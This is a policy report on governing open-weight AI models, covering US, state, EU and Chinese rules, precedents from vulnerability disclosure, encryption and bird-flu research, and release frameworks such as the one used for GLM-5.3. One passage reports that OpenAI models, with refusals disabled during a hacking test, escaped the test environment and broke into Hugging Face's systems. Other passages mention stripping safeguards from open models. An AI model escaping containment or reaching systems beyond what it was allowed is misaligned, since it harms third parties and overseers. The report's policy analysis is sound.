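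In August 2026 the White House introduced a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. People familiar with it told CNN (*Open vs. closed: The debate shaping the future of AI*, 2026) that it is voluntary and, at least for now, covers only the most powerful closed models. It excludes open models, including Chinese ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its exact terms.

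The risks would suggest nearly the opposite approach. A developer can still fix a hosted model after launch, but a review must happen before publication to stop an open model from spreading a dangerous ability. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

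The White House could answer that a voluntary American review has no power over Moonshot or Z.ai, and that American open models are too far behind to need review. By Raschka's measure, the best of them was about six months behind in December. But a capability threshold would exclude weak models without exempting all open ones, and it would already be in place if an American company's open model caught up.

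Testers can also review a Chinese model before its weights are released. Kimi K3 was first offered as a hosted service, and the British and American testers published their evaluation four days before Moonshot released the weights. The testers had no power to delay the release, but their evaluation gave defenders some warning.

### California and New York

The strongest American safety duties come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before making such a model available, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments. All covered developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents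 to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The law applies to a developer that lets others use, modify or copy its model, so it covers downloads as well as hosted access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

California's definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Because other AI models don't count as such a source, a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by showing that another model provides the same information. This partly avoids the problem of successive releases that each look harmless compared with the last.

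The revenue test works less well for open models. A startup that gives its best model away may earn far less than $500 million and so owe only the shorter report, even though its model could be as dangerous as a large company's. Revenue gives some indication of whether a company can pay for safety work, but very little indication of how much harm its weights could do. Lawmakers still had a good reason to spare small companies the paperwork.

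These state duties may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

### Why export controls fit published weights badly

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology, information or money across borders. They work best when both the exporter and the customer can be identified. A company that publishes model weights online has no customer to name on a licence application, and anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on.

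American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, also exempt most published material. The Biden administration kept that exemption in January 2025, when it created a licence requirement for model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open ones. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already download the stronger model.

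*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule in May 2025, before it had much effect.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulation establishes this. It adds that Anthropic could plausibly claim the exemption for widely disseminated software. If the government's reading is right, an American company may need a licence to let one foreign customer use its model under supervision, but perhaps not once it has released the weights publicly. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreign attackers should not favour the kind of release that is harder to control.

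### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work on open-weight models only at certain chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the computing power developers need to train a model. Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so officials can track them much more easily than a model file.

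Companies can also rent chips in another country, which the government has begun to restrict. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because buyers might divert them to China.

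BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* would also have relied on cloud companies to help control the export of model weights. A cloud company that helped a foreign customer train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. Cloud companies are well placed to ask because they know about a training run months before anyone else can see the model. But the rule exempted published weights, so a customer could have answered that it planned to publish them.

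Controls on computing power affect future models but not K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. They slow both open and closed Chinese developers, and could push some towards openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training new models. This gives them more reason to publish their weights and let others supply the chips.

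### Are model weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2024, the Cornell law professor G.S. Hans pointed to Bernstein v. United States, a 1990s case about encryption software. An appeals court ruled that export restrictions on source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion, but other courts have relied on its reasoning, and Hans expected that AI companies might too (Export Compliance Daily, *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*, 2024).

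The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla similarly warned that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Lawfare article that reports their comment argues against a general right of this kind.

The comparison between model weights and source code is imperfect. Programmers write source code and read one another's, so it communicates ideas even when nobody runs it. An automated process produces weights, and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. But researchers do use published weights in scientific discussion, as Ai2 does when it releases hundreds of snapshots so that others can check how a model learned. A court might protect that release more strongly than a company's decision to give away a commercial product.

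Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them to some extent. Courts have usually been more lenient towards rules about what software does than rules about the ideas it expresses. The government would have to show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against publishing models that can design a dangerous virus would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on all large open models.

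A licence raises an extra difficulty because the government would decide in advance what people may publish. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and it required prompt court review. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants First Amendment protections in any licensing system regardless. This is sensible because deadlines and court review would also protect developers from an agency that never answers.

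The free-speech argument is weaker for hosted models, whose developers keep the weights private. It also matters less for laws like California's, which require a developer to publish a safety report but do not stop it from publishing the model.

### China wants openness and control

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that Xi turned next to security and "controllability". Under a 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI, the state likewise gives equal weight to development and security. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

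China has detailed rules for AI services that companies offer to the public there. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, register its algorithm, and take responsibility for what the service produces. These duties apply to whoever provides the service, even if the company runs someone else's open model. Webster doubts that China will ban open releases out of fear of dissidents, because people there must verify their identity to get online and the most capable models can require millions of dollars in hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a ban.

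Webster wrote in August, before the Commerce Ministry published its draft export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

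The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. K3 would not need a licence, because its weights have already spread around the world. A new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so if the model involves a listed technology, the first release would presumably need a licence. After that release, a government can no longer stop the weights from spreading.

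How strict this would be depends on what "simpler" means. If the ministry checks only that an application is complete, little will change. If officials can refuse without giving reasons, they could end open releases of China's best models without announcing a ban. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft, so the new procedure has not stopped releases near the frontier.

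### One model, released in two ways

Suppose an American company with $1 billion in yearly revenue has trained a near-frontier model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to launch in February 2027 and must choose between hosting the model and publishing its weights under the MIT licence.

In Europe, the company has nearly the same duties whether it releases the model openly or keeps it closed. The model passed the European threshold a twentieth of the way through its training, so the company should have notified the Commission long before launch. It must test the model, reduce the risks and prepare the documentation either way, because the MIT licence no longer exempts it. California and New York require the same framework, report and incident procedure for both kinds of release.

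The federal government treats the hosted and open models differently. It would invite the company to submit the hosted model for review but, as far as is publicly known, not the open one. An order like June's could also require a licence before foreigners use the hosted model. In China, the company would need to pass the security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. If it published the weights, any Chinese company that built a public chatbot on them would have to pass the assessment instead.

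Companies that release open models have much the same duty to track serious incidents as companies that host their models, but hardly any means of doing so. If someone removes a model's refusals after launch and uses it to attack a hospital in France, a company that hosts the model can search its logs, close the attacker's account and tell the European Commission what happened. If the model is open, the company may learn about the attack from the news. Parts of California's definition of an incident also fit open models poorly, because they concern unauthorised access to the weights or unauthorised changes to them, whereas the MIT licence allows anyone to access and change the weights.

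The person who removed the refusals has probably broken criminal law but has no duties as a developer under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute, which here is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Lowering the limit enough to cover the attacker would also burden the thousands of businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

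The Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its turnover, about $30 million, if it had neglected its duties. It could also restrict access to the model. The restriction would take effect within hours for a hosted model but would not affect existing copies of an open one.

If the developer were Chinese, its duties under European law would be the same. California's duties would also apply, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty in China. Under the draft export controls, the company could sell Americans access to the hosted model without a licence, but might need one to publish the weights.

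### Where the rules agree and where they collide

Europe, California and New York all allow companies to publish the weights of powerful models, at least for now. They also agree that developers of powerful models should assess the models' dangers and publish or report the results, whether or not they release the weights. A company could use most of the same safety work in all three places.

California and Europe also both exempt model weights that anyone can download from their security measures. California requires large developers to protect "unreleased" weights. Europe's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, ends the security measures for a model's weights once they are public.

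The differences in compute thresholds and deadlines are mostly a nuisance. A company whose model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 operations has safety duties in Europe but none under California's or New York's law. If the model exceeds 10^26, the company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by always keeping to the shorter one.

The conflict over exports is more serious. In June the United States tried to stop foreigners from using a hosted model, but its rules generally exempt published weights. China's draft would let foreigners use a hosted model but require a company to get permission before sending restricted weights abroad. A company with research teams in both countries could have to satisfy both systems for one model, and neither government has much reason to change its rules to suit the other. The United States wants to keep its best closed models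 away from Chinese users, while China wants foreigners to depend on its AI without having everything they need to reproduce it.

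## How were earlier disputes over publishing dangerous knowledge settled?

The rules for model weights are new, but people have argued before over whether to publish something that could help both attackers and defenders. The disputes over software flaws, encryption and bird flu research lasted long enough to show how such arguments end, and none ended with everyone agreeing about the danger.

| Dispute | What people settled on | How long it took | Who still objects |
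|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | A voluntary procedure: a private report, then publication by a deadline | About two decades | Some software companies, and China's government |
| Encryption | A US rule that lets anyone publish source code | About nine years | Police and intelligence agencies that want access to messages |
| Bird flu research | A truce over two papers, then changing rules on funding | Under a year for the papers; the rules are still changing after almost 15 | Scientists who find the rules too broad, and critics who want them to cover private research |

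### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

In the 1990s, someone who found a security flaw could tell the software's maker privately and wait, sometimes indefinitely, or post the details on a public mailing list, a practice called full disclosure. Supporters of full disclosure said that companies ignored flaws until somebody embarrassed them. The companies replied that publishing flaws helped criminals exploit them. The compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it, and then publishes.

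That left the question of who sets the publication date. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the software companies decide. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that finds flaws in widely used software, recalls that many repairs took over six months and some never came. The team therefore began setting the date itself. A company now has 90 days to release a repair. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install it, then publishes the details. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the repair is nearly ready. When criminals are already using a flaw, the company has seven days.

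By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a repair was available, so companies had met the deadline about 95% of the time. One company responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google has allowed very few exceptions. It waited 216 days in the best-known case, a group of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown.

No law made 90 days the standard, and other groups use different periods. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, waits 120. Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero would start naming the company and product within about a week of each report, without describing the flaw. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of these reports, shows that Apple has until 28 January 2027 to fix flaws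 it learned of on 30 October.

Microsoft complained in January 2015 that Google had published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled repair, and Google added a 14-day extension to its publication deadline the next month. China went further in 2021 by barring researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has repaired it.

Project Zero answers such complaints by arguing that one flaw is usually only part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw. That was a good argument when few people had the skill. GLM-5.3 can now turn a Firefox patch into a working exploit for about $1,000, which weakens both the argument and the assumption that users can safely take 30 days to update.

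### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and immediate publication

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that chooses how long to keep a software flaw secret and a company that chooses when to release a patch. The company typically takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks. The public body can speed up the patch by shortening the period of secrecy. Waiting longer doesn't always produce a better patch.

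To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that fixing a flaw in *t* months costs the company $9 million ÷ *t*, because rushing is expensive. Attacks cost users $1 million a month while the flaw is secret, because only a few attackers find it themselves, and $8 million a month after publication. The company bears a quarter of these losses through refunds and lost customers.

total cost = cost of the repair + users' losses

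| Policy | Repair arrives after | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret until the repair | 6 months | $7.5 million |
| Publish after 3 months | 3 months | $6 million |
| Publish at once | 2.1 months | $21.2 million |

With no deadline, the company saves money on the repair in a way that harms its users. With a three-month deadline, it finishes just in time because each further month of delay would cost it $2 million. Immediate publication shortens the repair a little more, to two months, but exposes users for that whole time.

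Researchers and software companies can follow the deadline even if they distrust each other and disagree about how dangerous publication is. After handling a few hundred flaws this way, they can check whether repairs have become faster.

### Encryption: argument, courts or commerce?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

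Export controls were hard to apply to information. In 1994 the State Department let people export a textbook by Bruce Schneier with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

AI companies may now rely on the Bernstein case, which began in 1995 when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. He won in a district court and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one in an appeals court. Before a larger group of judges could rehear the case, the government changed its rules. From January 2000, anyone could put encryption source code on a public website without a licence, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. Since 2021, most publishers of such code have not had to send either.

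The change took more than argument. An expert committee of the National Research Council recommended loosening the controls in 1996, but the government kept most of them for another three years. The courts put more pressure on officials, who risked a broad ruling against them if Bernstein's case continued. But that case was about source code, and the new rules also freed most finished commercial products, which his free-speech argument would have done little to help.

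Commercial pressure explains the relaxation of US export controls on encryption better than the court cases do. Customers abroad could already buy strong encryption from other countries' companies, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping the technology from foreigners. Online shopping also needed strong encryption, and more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The courts probably affected the timing of the change and how the new rules treated source code.

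The agencies that lost the argument over encryption exports still consider the spread of encryption dangerous. They now argue that companies should be able to unlock messages or phones for investigators, as the FBI demanded of Apple in 2016.

### Bird flu: two papers and a truce

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among humans. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse.

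The question went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government and had no power to stop publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. It recommended removing the details needed to repeat the experiments.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers and explained their data, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision.

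NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority now believed the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's virus was probably as lethal as the natural strain, and doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. New facts changed most members' votes, but members still disagreed about what the same data showed.

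Both camps wanted a secure way to share sensitive details only with people who needed them for public health or security. No such system existed, so in practice the details could be shared with either everyone or almost no one.

The American government dropped its opposition to publication in April. *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the Dutch government was still using export-control law to keep Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. The Dutch government soon granted him a licence, and both papers were published by the end of June.

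### From the papers to the laboratory

The later rules mainly covered which experiments the government would fund. From 2013, the US health department would fund certain H5N1 studies only if they met seven conditions. One was that the altered virus could also evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a virus that would never appear outside a laboratory creates a danger without preparing anyone for a real outbreak.

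Accidents at government laboratories in 2014, including shipments of live anthrax, led to a pause in federal funding for some research on flu and coronaviruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a broader review process. Only four proposals went through that process over the next seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might produce such viruses. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, had already found no consensus on how to oversee such research.

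The most recent attempt is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the earlier policies in July. It bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. A new independent body will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees, and those that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

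The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are too broad and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

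The policy binds only institutions that take federal money. It allows purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or institution on a US list of concern. Under the policy, research institutions are not to release information that would compromise national security, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Journals only "should consider" special review procedures, so they still largely make the final decision on a dangerous paper, fifteen years after the board's first vote.

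### A published model has no repair

The deadline for software flaws works because one company can usually write the repair, and once users install it, the published information becomes nearly harmless. A model that is good at hacking can help attackers find flaws in thousands of programs, and no single company can repair them all. The developer also can't withdraw the model once it is published. A deadline for publishing a model therefore puts pressure on a huge number of defenders, many of whom may not know that the deadline exists.

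The workload is also larger. Project Zero's 2,131 flaws accumulated over about eleven years, whereas Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 within months. Ninety days may be enough for a company to handle three reports, but a volunteer who receives three hundred needs longer.

Commey links the two cases by treating the defender-first window as a disclosure delay in which selected defenders take the place of the company writing the repair. Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A programme that gives a powerful model to hundreds of security teams could have the same problems, though the developer of a hosted model can at least cut off a team that abuses its access.

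### One model, many uses

Researchers can set a separate publication deadline for each software flaw, and an editor can cut a few dangerous paragraphs from a paper. But developers release a model's weights all at once, so they have to choose a single date for all its uses, including translation, programming, virology and crime. The nearest equivalent to cutting paragraphs is removing dangerous abilities before release, which looks promising for biology but has worked poorly for hacking.

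Encryption is a closer match in this respect, since the same software protects banks and criminals and nobody can recall it once it is public. Foreign substitutes also weakened the American controls, much as Chinese open-weight models weaken the case for an American ban today. But encryption mostly protects its users. Its main drawback is that investigators can't read some messages, whereas a capable model can carry out an attack or help to plan one. The relaxation of those controls in 2000 is therefore a good precedent for publishing ordinary models but a poor one for publishing a model that could help someone make a virus more contagious.

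Bird flu is the better precedent for that case, because neither a paper nor a virus can be taken back. The advisory board concluded that people should look for the danger early in a project, before a paper is ready to publish. For a model, that would mean testing during training as well as just before release. AI developers also have an option the board lacked in 2012, when it had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one. They can host a model and let an approved vaccine laboratory use it without giving the laboratory a copy.

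But governments have less power over AI developers than over virologists. The influenza rules work mainly because universities need federal grants, but Moonshot and OpenAI do not need them. A comparable rule for AI would need a law, or a customer important enough to insist on it.

A settlement over AI models would also have to come sooner than the one over encryption exports, which took about nine years. Open-weight models now match closed ones within months, so a rule written for one model could be out of date before it took effect. A procedure can last longer. Project Zero has changed its grace period and what it announces, but it has kept its 90-day disclosure limit for over a decade because the limit applies to any flaw, including those nobody has found yet.

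## What would a release policy that depends on context look like?

A single deadline can work for every software flaw, but AI models' capabilities vary too much for a single release rule. Several groups have therefore proposed judging how dangerous each model is before deciding how to release it.

The most detailed example is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, developed it jointly. The framework is voluntary and covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models, so it excludes most open models.

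### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework asks a developer to weigh four things together:

- The deployment environment, meaning where and how people will run the model. Once the weights are public, that could be anywhere, with or without filters.
- The threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm. The possible attackers range from ordinary users with ready-made tricks, through skilled developers with one server and professional teams, to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer.
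- The enabling capability, meaning what the model can do after a well-resourced expert has removed its safeguards and trained it further. Skills that an attack can't do without matter most.
- Societal resilience, meaning how well people can withstand and recover from an attack, for example through quick software updates or checks on orders for DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together outpace society's resilience. None of these four factors has a unit of measurement, and Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment". Because the threshold depends on circumstances, a model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, after hospitals have replaced their old machines.

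| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, hosts the model, or limits access to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" | Suspends or postpones release and reassesses the model |

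The red lines come from a companion document on frontier models in general, and cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues argue that each threshold should be set at a lower level of ability for open models than for hosted ones, because an open model's developer can't step in later, but they don't say how much lower.

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of them gets the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model on par with them gets standard tests, and one well behind gets a simplified check.

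Comparing a new model with the best closed models saves effort, but it is a poor way to judge the risk of misuse. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models at writing exploits, yet it added danger because criminals couldn't use those models freely. The open models that Raschka measured also trailed the closed frontier, so the strictest treatment would have applied to none of them. A better measure would be how far a new model is ahead of anything an attacker can already run without safeguards.

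### The European tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a simpler scheme. Most models would stay open. A model that passes a danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with checked credentials, as medical data from the UK Biobank does. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that doesn't give them its weights. A model that nobody can release safely would stay unreleased.

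The two schemes share a middle tier but differ in who decides. Tse and colleagues leave the decision to the developer. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues also put more of the burden of proof on the developer, who should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable.

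The comparison with medical data suits sandboxed access better than downloading the weights. UK Biobank can punish a researcher who leaks records, and the harm falls mostly on the people in those records, whereas a researcher who leaks weights makes the model available to everyone.

### Testing every capable model

Anthropic wants the law to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Smaller developers would be exempt, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya.

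There is good reason to include closed models. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were OpenAI's own. They were taking an internal hacking test, with some of their refusals switched off, when they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI took about ten days to notice, according to Mishcon de Reya. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent this, so any testing law should also cover how developers contain a model while they test it.

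Anthropic's proposal leaves much of the design open. A workable version might run like this:

1. Near the end of training, the developer runs a short screening test for hacking and biology. A model that scores below an agreed mark needs no further tests.
2. A model above the mark goes to an outside tester. If the developer plans to host it, the tester attacks it with its safeguards on. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the tester also removes the safeguards and trains the model to be as dangerous as possible.
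3. The tester reports by a fixed date, so that an agency can't block a release by doing nothing.
4. The developer publishes a summary and can challenge an adverse result in court.
5. The tester repeats the affected tests after any major change in training, tools or type of release, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

The same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download, because the tester would judge what an attacker would get in each case. Supporters of open weights might call that discrimination. No law described earlier goes this far. Europe requires the developers of the largest models to test them, but developers don't need an outsider's approval to publish.

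### Three invented models

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework is easier to judge with examples. Suppose three developers want to publish their models' weights. The first has a translation model small enough to run on a phone, the second has a coding model as good as the best closed ones, and the third has a model that is more capable than any closed model and very good at virology.

| | Translation model | Coding model | Biology model |
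|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Phones, often offline | Rented servers anywhere | Rented servers anywhere |
| Main threat | Scammers | Gangs using a copy that a skilled team has altered | People with laboratory training, and hostile states |
| Capability after tampering | Fluent messages in 40 languages | Working exploits in 35% of test tasks | Finds errors in failed virus experiments as well as an expert |
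| Resilience | Banks already block many scams | Browsers update quickly, hospital machines slowly | A new vaccine takes months at best |
| Likely zone | Green | Yellow | Red |

The translation model is far enough from the frontier that a simplified check would do. Two assessors could still disagree about the risk of scams. One might point to a language that few foreign criminals write well and argue that the model would make its speakers easier to scam. The other might reply that free tools already translate into that language. Both would probably publish the model, though the first might warn local banks beforehand.

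The coding model is a much harder case. Suppose that, with its safeguards off, the best closed model writes exploits in 40% of the same tasks, and the best existing open model does so in 20%. An assessor who compares the new model with the closed one finds no new capability, and might publish it after a few weeks of hosting. An assessor who compares it with what a gang can already download sees the success rate rise from 20% to 35%, and might wait until the makers of widely used software have used the hosted version to search their code for vulnerabilities. Both are following the framework, under which developers should compare a model with existing tools and proprietary models, but which doesn't specify which comparison should take priority.

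They could also disagree about the 35%, because that figure depends on how hard the testers tried. A small team with one server might have reached only 25%. For example, a low-budget tampering test of GLM-5.2 would probably have missed most of the exploit-writing skill that Z.ai added when it trained the model further to produce GLM-5.3.

Even if both assessors choose yellow, the framework has no rule for when yellow ends. The developer would have to set a condition for ending it, such as repairing the most serious flaws its partners found.

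Assessors could disagree about the evidence on the biology model. A sceptical assessor could cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better on the core laboratory tasks than those without it, and argue that success at written troubleshooting is weak evidence of danger. They might then choose yellow and let approved laboratories download the weights. A cautious assessor would reply that a trained virologist may need only the one correction the model supplies, and would choose red.

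The cautious assessor has the better case, because downloads leak. If 50 laboratories had a copy and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The 1% figure is invented, but Meta's first LLaMA model did leak within about a week of its release. The developer could avoid most of this risk by hosting the biology model for the same laboratories. It could also train a second version without the virology data and have it assessed separately. Neither assessor would put the full weights online for everyone, so the framework settles the most important question despite their disagreement.

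### What happened with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because of the model's hacking ability. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of staged release. Z.ai helped write the standard by which its own release looks good, and that standard came out more than two months after the release.

By their account, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access to the hosted model, and the weights were released last. Customers could subscribe for $18 to $168 a month before the weights were out, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security companies helped Z.ai test the model. Some of them may have been the vetted partners.

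Z.ai published both GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests and a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan programs for flaws, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports. These helped defenders, who could start searching for flaws before criminals had their own copies of the model.

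The safeguards were less useful. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training remains when someone runs a private copy, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques.

Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It had set that interval before finishing the extra safety evaluation, which suggests that the schedule influenced the release more than the results did. If a release depends on passing a test, its date should stay open until the test is finished. Two weeks was also close to ordinary commercial practice. Moonshot had waited eleven days with K3, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as available only through Z.ai's service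 two days before its weights appeared.

The delay also didn't cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights to the full model's 753 billion. Z.ai published Flash's weights while the full model's were still private. Whether this undermined the delay depends on how well Flash can hack, and developers who stage a release should assess every version's hacking ability.

The licence for the full model also requires a security review from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to outside customers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. This requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which probably already have the best security teams, but exempts the small, careless hosts that a criminal would look for.

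Government testers published their results only after the model's weights were released. CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after the release. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment 63 days after the release, on 30 October according to 日本時事新聞. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* appeared 22 days after the previous model's release. But UK AISI and CAISI reported on K3 before its weights came out, so earlier testing is possible.

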